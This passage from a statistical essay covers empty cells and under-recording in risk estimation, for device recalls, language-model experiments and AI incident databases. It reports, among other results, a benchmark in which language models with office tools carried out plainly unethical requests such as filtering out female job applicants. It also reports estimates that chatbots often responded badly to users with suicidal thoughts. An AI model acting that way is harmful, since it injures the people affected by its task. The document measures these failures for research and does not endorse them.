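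| Category with no recalls | Devices | Expected recalls at the reference rate | Firth odds ratio | log-F(1,1) odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from 510(k) | 2 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 0.75 |
| Anaesthesiology | 9 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.46 |
| Ophthalmic | 10 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| De novo | 22 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Canadian applicants | 33 | 1.90 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Firth's penalty reverses the sign in the top three rows, making each category look riskier than its reference. This matches the half-incident rule, since we would expect fewer than half a recall in each of those categories. The log-F prior keeps all five estimates below 1, but this is not good evidence that anaesthesiology devices are twice as safe as radiology devices, because nine devices without a recall are compatible with a recall risk as high as 28%.

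### Language-model experiments that kept the empty cell

Experiments on language models avoid the main difficulties of incident data, unknown exposure and unreported outcomes, because the researchers choose the prompts and record every answer. They still get empty cells because some models always behave the same way under some conditions.

In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested when chatbots refer people in distress to professional help. They wrote 840 prompts covering 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity with five wordings per level. Level 0 describes no symptom ("I've been sleeping well"). Eight models answered every prompt, and another model judged whether each answer contained a referral to a mental health professional, a healthcare professional or a helpline. Sometimes a model made no referrals at level 0, so the researchers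 used Firth's penalty when comparing each level with the one below it.

All eight models made more referrals to mental health professionals when a prompt disclosed a mild symptom than when it disclosed none (level 0). Their responses to further increases in severity varied. Firth's penalty suits the first comparison. Each level has 210 prompts, so if a model made 40 referrals for mild symptoms and none at level 0, the expected count at level 0 with no effect of severity would be about 40. This is far above the half-event threshold, so the direction of the effect is reliable. The odds ratio, about 100 in this example, still depends on the half referral that the penalty adds to the empty cell. Benson and colleagues used profile intervals and likelihood ratio tests, which suit such cells.

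The helpline results are less secure. Four of the models rarely gave a helpline, and each model's regression has 45 coefficients, so the penalty can add up to 22.5 imaginary referrals to the predicted total. If a model had given helplines in 20 of its 840 answers, the penalty would roughly double that total. This doesn't affect the referral rates in the paper, which Benson and colleagues calculated directly from the answers. But when a model with few referrals shows no significant response to severity, it may ignore severity, or there may have been too few referrals to detect a response.

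They later repeated the prompts in longer conversations. Telling a model to play a fictional character cut referrals by more than half for most models. These experiments had five or ten times as many answers, and more of the severity effects were statistically significant, although their sizes were similar. But the added answers reuse the same 840 disclosures, and the regression as described treats them as independent observations. Firth's penalty corrects for small samples but not for this repetition, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

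The size of a coefficient from an empty cell is a bigger problem in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). The study collected 11,519 choices that models made between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded either as gains ("200 people are saved") or as losses ("400 people will die"). Before choosing, a model could read up to a set number of cards with further information. Some models took the safe option every time under gain wording, so ordinary logistic regression would have failed.

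The table gives some of their results, combined across all versions of the scenarios. The gap is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording.

| Model and card limit | Gap (percentage points) | Firth log odds ratio for loss wording (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no cards | 30 | −2.1 (−2.7 to −1.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, four cards | 8 | −2.1 (−3.4 to −0.7) |
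| GPT-4o-mini, no cards | 67 | −4.1 (−4.7 to −3.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini, four cards | 58 | −7.1 (−9.8 to −4.3) |
| GPT-4.1, no cards | 59 | −10.1 (−13.2 to −7.0) |

Gemini's gap fell by almost three quarters while its log odds ratio stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini's gap also shrank, but its log odds ratio became much more extreme because the model chose the safe option in all 240 four-card runs with gain wording. Adding half a run to each count gives a log odds ratio of −6.5, close to the published −7.1 from the fuller model. With ten times as many runs and the same behaviour, it would be −8.8, so the coefficient depends partly on the number of runs.

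Chandramouli and Gernand warn readers to compare the signs and intervals of the estimates, not their sizes, and use the percentage gap as their main measure. This measure is sensible because a difference between two percentages stays finite even when one of them is 0 or 100. Their Firth intervals are Wald intervals, which are symmetric and therefore the wrong shape for an empty cell. For the simple GPT-4o-mini calculation, the Wald interval runs from −9.3 to −3.7, while the profile interval runs from about −11.4 to −4.6. Both exclude zero by a wide margin, but the choice of interval could matter for the borderline results.

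### Leaving out the safest models

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) dropped their empty categories. They gave 30 language models a set of office tools and asked for things that were plainly wrong, such as filtering out female job applicants. Each of the 108 requests came in five languages and six versions with different social pressure. Each ran under two system prompts, one with an instruction to refuse unethical requests and a neutral one without it, for a total of 194,400 trials.

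Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never took a harmful action. The researchers wanted a separate intercept for every model, but the intercepts for these three would have been minus infinity. They therefore fitted the regression to the other 27 models and 174,928 trials. The odds of a harmful action were 11.47 times as high under the neutral prompt (interval 6.54 to 20.10).

Dropping the three safest models, like dropping other empty categories, does not distort that odds ratio, but it changes which models the result describes. Across all 30 models, harmful actions rose from 2.76% of trials to 13.64% when the neutral prompt replaced the ethical one, an increase of 10.9 percentage points. Without those three models, the increase would be about 12.1 points. The smaller figure is the better measure of how much the prompt matters for models in general.

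The regression also discards the zeros from three models, which may be the most useful evidence about safety in the data. At the average rate of 8.2%, we would expect about 530 harmful actions in one model's 6,480 trials, so zero is overwhelming evidence that a model did better than average on these requests. Firth's penalty would have worked well for the model intercepts here, giving each of the three models an estimated risk of about 0.008%, which is far below average but not zero.

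The zeros are less informative about which of the best models is safest. GPT-5-mini took three harmful actions and stayed in the regression. A model with the same true rate would have a 5% chance of taking none, so a zero count is only weak evidence that an excluded model is safer than GPT-5-mini. The trials also repeat the same 108 requests about 60 times each. If each request counts as one observation, a model with no recorded failures could still fail on up to 2.7% of new requests.

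The three models made no tool calls in response to the harmful requests, which could mean good judgment or an inability to use the tools. To distinguish between these, Bonás and colleagues ran 3,300 trials with matched harmless requests, a control that analysts of real deployments rarely have. The models completed the task in 82.8% of these trials.

### When the choice of method changes the answer

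*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is a rare direct comparison of Firth's penalty, ridge regression and a hierarchical model on AI data. The study used 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. Twelve language models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 physicians answered each dilemma once. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each respondent gave to four values: patient autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice.

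They measured how far each alternative method moved these profiles from the ordinary logistic estimates, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. For comparison, GPT-5.2's profile was 0.176 away from the physicians' group profile. Firth's penalty moved the profiles by an average of 0.000009. Ridge regression moved them by 0.0005 with the weakest penalty and 0.051 with the strongest. The hierarchical model, which pulls respondents towards their group's average, moved the language models' profiles by 0.009 and individual physicians' profiles by 0.024.

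Firth's penalty had a tiny effect, as we would expect with four coefficients and 500 choices per model, so we can learn little from this result about sparse data. Analysts can use the same kind of comparison to test whether a penalty matters. Chandak and colleagues went further than most by trying six strengths of ridge penalty.

The hierarchical model also changed a conclusion about how many language models had values outside the range of the physicians. The main analysis found four. Under the hierarchical model, those four had at least a 97% probability of lying outside the range, and another four had a probability between 88% and 94%. Each physician made only one choice per dilemma, so the hierarchical model pulled the physicians' estimated values strongly towards their average. This narrowed their range and left more language models outside it. The count also depends on the cut-off, and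 at 95% the hierarchical model gives the same four as the main analysis.

When an analyst compares one heavily used AI system with many lightly used ones, partial pooling makes the lightly used systems' estimated risks look alike. The heavily used system may then look unusual even if its risk is ordinary.

### Public incident databases

A search of preprints in late 2026 found no study that used Firth's penalty or a Bayesian prior to estimate incident risk by category from a public AI incident database. Such work may exist, because the search did not cover the wider web or studies of self-driving car crashes, where mileage measures exposure. The result is consistent with *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a 2026 review that describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and gives examples such as fault-tree analysis, which reconstructs the causes of a single event.

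The lack of exposure data is probably the main obstacle to estimating probabilities from incident data. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) gives this and unreported incidents as reasons for not making such estimates. Its illustration of an incident data set consists of word clouds of algorithms and causes of failure.

Many of the predictors are missing too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the news articles behind the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it could use. Someone coding autonomy from a news story often has to guess whether a human approved the action, and a prior on the effect of autonomy does not correct wrong guesses.

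Researchers have mostly described the records or looked for trends. Giudici and colleagues, for example, worked with 30 severity ratings for each incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) fitted straight-line trends to the number of self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025 and to a version that gave severe cases more weight. The simple count had levelled off, while the weighted count rose (p = 0.078). The paper suggests that incidents may be becoming more serious, but 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, and only three were "substantial", each with a weight of 10. Moving one or two of those three to a different year could change the weighted trend.

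General statistical advice on separation also helps explain what the AI studies did. *Adressing Separation* describes merging groups, binning values and dropping the variable that causes separation as the first resort when researchers cannot influence the number of events. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) treats reliable diagnosis as necessary before any remedy. Bonás and colleagues named the three models that caused separation, so readers can work out the effect of excluding them. Readers can tell that the device study merged specialties only because an earlier paper had published the finer counts.

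## What no prior can repair: unreported incidents and unknown exposure

Firth's penalty, the priors and partial pooling all gave C, with no incidents in 5,000 deployments, a lower estimated risk than A, with 20 in 10,000. These estimates all rely on the assumption that an incident in C was as likely to be recorded as one in A. Researchers can ensure this in their own experiments, and a device registry linked to recalls comes close. The assumption may be badly wrong for a database built mostly from news reports, and a prior on C's effect does not correct for that.

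### Three factors, one count

The number of incidents that an analyst should expect to find in a database is

expected recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × recording probability.

The recording probability is the chance that an incident, once it has happened, ends up in the database.

Suppose that half of A's incidents are recorded. Its 20 recorded incidents then imply about 40 actual incidents, a true rate of 0.4%. If C has the same true rate, it had about 20 incidents. If only 5% of those were recorded, we would expect one recorded incident in C, and the probability of seeing none would be 0.37. If half were recorded, as in A, that probability would be 0.00005. With the lower recording rate, the same data therefore give little reason to think C is safer than A.

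Other combinations lead to the same expected count:

| Explanation | Deployments in real use | True rate | Recording probability | Expected recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recording | 5,000 | 0.4% | 5% | 1 |
| Low risk | 5,000 | 0.02% | 100% | 1 |
| Overstated exposure | 500 | 0.4% | 50% | 1 |

In the last row, 4,500 of the 5,000 listed deployments are idle. The probability of any recorded count depends only on the product of the three factors, so recorded counts alone cannot provide evidence for one row over another.

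An analyst who knew the recording probabilities could correct for them by adding their logarithms to the offset of a Poisson regression, alongside the logarithm of exposure. With recording probabilities of 50% for A and 5% for C, and the normal prior with standard deviation 1, this correction raises C's odds ratio from 0.18 to 0.57. The ratio's interval changes from 0.04–0.53 to 0.10–2.2, and the probability that C is safer falls from above 99.9% to about 79%.

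When the analyst doesn't know the recording probabilities, a difference in recording between categories has the same effect on the data as a difference in risk. The regression can estimate only their combined effect, and a prior on the coefficient shrinks that combined effect. If the true incident rates are equal, more data only brings the estimated odds ratio for C closer to 0.1, the ratio of the two recording probabilities.

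### How incidents drop out of the record

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Detection: the harm is noticeable.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
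6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses compound across the six stages. If 89% of incidents pass each stage, half get through all six, but if 61% pass each stage, only 5% do. A moderate disadvantage at every stage is therefore enough to produce the tenfold gap between A and C, even without a cover-up in C.

Incidents are most likely to be recorded when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and when the victims speak English and can draw public attention to the harm. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral fits this description. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

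This complicates the regressions because their predictors include sector and type of user. An internal tool for trained staff may cause as much harm per use as a consumer chatbot but leave much less public evidence. Autonomy could also affect what gets recorded, since a bad output stopped by a human reviewer leaves no record unless someone logs the near miss. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, point out that aviation has mature confidential systems for reporting near misses, while those in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised.

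An incident can also enter a database more than once. The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later may become a separate entry. For a heavily covered event, the recording "probability" is then the number of entries per incident, which can exceed one.

Reports also arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives an average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database. A category first deployed last quarter may therefore look safe mainly because it is new.

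### The news record against a mandatory one

To measure a recording probability, an analyst needs a nearly complete list of incidents for comparison. California has one for self-driving cars. Companies testing them on public roads had to report any collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

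The database had at most four incidents in a month, while California's mandatory record had as many as 22 collisions. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, but California's record had at least one collision in every month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

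The paper also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", by the level and trend of incidents. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

These figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. The paper counts 85 overlapping months, but its stated dates span only 74, and the database series seems to include some crashes outside California. The phase test also had little chance of success, because any month without a recorded incident is assigned to a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", which never occurs in the mandatory series. In the remaining 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

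Sparse counts would produce a low correlation even if every collision were equally likely to be recorded. If California averaged eight collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database recorded a random 8% of them, about 55% of months in the database would be empty, close to the real figure, and the correlation would be about 0.46. A steady but very low recording rate could therefore explain the empty months. The observed correlation is well below 0.46, which suggests that the recording rate also varied or that the two series cover different crashes.

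I expect the database to record minor incidents in factories or credit scoring no better than it records minor self-driving collisions, because self-driving cars get a lot of press and a few identifiable companies operate them. But the comparison doesn't provide a recording probability for those other sectors. It also doesn't show that the database misses deaths, because California's rule covers minor collisions that no newspaper would report. The bias in an odds ratio between sectors depends on how recording differs between them, but this comparison is between months within one sector, and nobody has measured the difference between sectors here.

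The mileage reports show what exposure data can add. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell. The paper concludes that growing use kept the counts up, rather than an increase in danger. That is reasonable, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

### A prior on the recording probability

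An analyst can treat the recording probability as another unknown and give it a prior. This is better than implicitly assuming that every incident is recorded, because the interval for the true rate then includes the uncertainty about reporting. But data cannot remove that part of the uncertainty. Suppose unlimited data had fixed the ratio of recorded rates, C to A, at exactly 0.1. If the analyst believes with 95% probability that C's recording probability is between 0.14 and 7.1 times A's, and has a flat prior on the true ratio, the 95% interval for the true ratio is still 0.014 to 0.71.

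Records that include severity allow a more ambitious model, as a study of car crashes shows. The US Crash Investigation Sampling System includes a crash only if at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, so many light bumps are missing. Morando (2025), in *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes*, took 572 vehicles from its 2022 records of rear-end crashes in which nobody was hurt. After weighting, they represent about 1.2 million vehicles. The measure of severity, x, is the change in a vehicle's speed at impact. The model for the recorded severities is

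density of x ∝ λe^(−λx) × 1/(1 + e^(−(x − μ)/σ)).

The exponential factor describes all crashes, reported or not, with light ones the most common. The other factor, the recording probability, rises along an S-shaped curve from near zero for the lightest bumps to one for severe crashes, and equals one half when x is μ. Morando gave all three parameters vague priors and fitted them to the recorded crashes.

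The records contained few very light crashes, and in the model this shortage results from missing reports. The fitted probability that a crash was recorded reached one half at about one and a half times the average severity of all crashes. Averaged over all crashes, the probability was a little under a quarter, so about 77% of the vehicles, or some 3.8 million, were missing from the records. Morando finds this plausible because an earlier estimate put under-reporting of damage-only crashes in general at 60%, and drivers often settle minor rear-end bumps privately.

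The 77% figure depends on the exponential curve, though. If light crashes were less common than moderate ones, the same records could be nearly complete. The model also assumes that almost every severe crash enters the database. If only half did, and lighter crashes were also half as likely to be recorded as the model assumes, the recorded severities would have the same distribution, but the true total would be twice the model's estimate. Morando advises caution until someone validates the figure with outside data.

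The published intervals don't reflect these problems. The interval for λ is 0.12 to 0.12, largely because the model treats 572 weighted vehicles as 1.2 million observations. Morando's simulated test, which uses 250 recorded crashes and the correct formulas, is more informative. Five plausible reconstructions added between 229 and 1,111 missing crashes, so the estimated missing share ranged from 48% to 82%. The true share was about 60%.

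An analyst of AI incidents could try something similar with severity ratings in a category that has plenty of records. A category with no recorded incidents has no severities to fit, so the analyst would have to borrow the recording curve from another category without knowing whether recording is the same in both.

### Bounds under a stated assumption

Bounds require weaker assumptions than a prior does. The analyst states how incomplete the records might be and reports every risk estimate consistent with that assumption. Srivastava and Sah recommend this approach for incident databases, using a method from the economist Charles Manski in which the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

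In a simple version, the analyst assumes that no more than a share ρ of incidents goes unrecorded in either category. The true rate ratio then lies between the recorded ratio times (1 − ρ) and the recorded ratio divided by (1 − ρ). In the earlier example with conversations as the exposure, medical advice had three times the recorded rate of customer service:

| Largest possible unrecorded share | Bounds on the true rate ratio |
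|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 to 6 |
| 67% | 1 to 9 |
| 90% | 0.3 to 30 |

The conclusion that medical advice is riskier holds unless more than two thirds of a category's incidents could be missing. These bounds don't include chance variation, which is considerable with counts of eight and six incidents.

For an empty category, it is easier to start from the conclusion that its risk is lower and find how much under-recording would undermine it. If C and A had equal true rates and equal recording probabilities, we would expect ten recorded incidents in C. If C's recording probability were 30% of A's, we would expect three, and the probability of seeing none would be 5%. C's record is therefore good evidence of lower risk as long as its incidents are at least 30% as likely to be recorded as A's. People who know both sectors can debate whether that condition holds without knowing any statistics.

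The upper limit on the absolute risk needs a similar adjustment, so the rule of three becomes 3/(deployments × recording probability). If 5% of incidents enter the record, C's limit rises from 0.06% to 1.2%. The formula gives 120% for B, so its fifty deployments put no upper limit on the risk.

Mengesha and colleagues use the recorded count as a lower bound on the true amount of harm. This is sensible for a category with many entries, once the analyst has removed duplicates. For a category with no recorded incidents, the lower bound is zero, which gives no information about the true amount. Nor can an analyst infer the ratio of harm between two categories from their lower bounds.

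### A second source

If two sources record incidents independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many incidents both have missed, a method epidemiologists call capture-recapture. Suppose one source lists 40 incidents in a sector, another lists 30, and 20 appear in both. The smaller source includes half of the larger one's incidents, so it probably includes about half of all incidents, and the total is about 60. The two sources together list 50 different incidents, so about 10 are missing from both.

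The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are poorly suited to estimating the total number of incidents from their overlap. Both depend on the news and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, probably share many of their sources. An incident recorded in one is therefore more likely to be recorded in the other, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. If neither has recorded any incidents, the calculation is zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

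Insurance claims would depend less on the press. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared incident database from public reports and their policyholders' private data. It also suggests that regulators collect figures on AI coverage, possibly including the number of policies in force, which would measure exposure. For now, most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, so insurers can't easily count it.

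AI companies' own figures can change a conclusion drawn from incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with American users who sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. For a better estimate, they combined usage and market share data with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. The estimated rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while database entries rose sixfold.

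I trust the direction more than the level. The response rates come from applying OpenAI's scores on challenging conversations to every conversation and every company's chatbot, so 60% is probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of only 58.6% to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per use was falling.

### When to give no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues would give no estimate if the uncertainty spanned more than a hundredfold range, and an analyst can quickly reach that limit. If exposure and the recording probability are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the true rate could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range, even before accounting for chance variation.

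They could not reach a classification for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce what they are doing and failed attempts go unreported, which makes both the amount of harm and the number of attempts hard to measure. They regard such a result as a finding because it identifies the data that need to be collected. An analyst who gives no risk estimate for a category with no recorded incidents can still publish the number of deployments and the probability of an incident being recorded at which the conclusion would change.

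### Reporting duties

A legal duty to report helps if it produces a complete count of some kind of incident, a measure of exposure, or both. California's rules for self-driving tests supplied both during the years of the comparison, but most AI-specific reporting duties don't give the public either one.

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission published a reporting template that November. The 2026 amendments did not delay these obligations, according to the National Law Review.

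The amendments did delay rules that matter more for comparing sectors. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 73 depends on that definition, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum was still waiting for the Commission's final guidance on Article 73.

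Both duties cover only serious incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues object that the legal definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The authorities that receive the reports have no mandate to combine or publish them. It is also unclear which incidents must be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

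American state laws are narrower. As of May 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applied to a few developers and covered only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar scope. Neither law requires public disclosure, so an analyst comparing hospitals with factories would learn almost nothing from them.

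The EU's monitoring rules may eventually provide more data on exposure. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how they perform after release, and the Commission's guidance on the monitoring plans is due by September 2027. If the plans included the number of deployments and the amount of use, regulators would have incident and exposure data from the same companies. Srivastava and Sah estimate that a study of how harm rises with automation would need such exposure data and more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from deployments with little automation.
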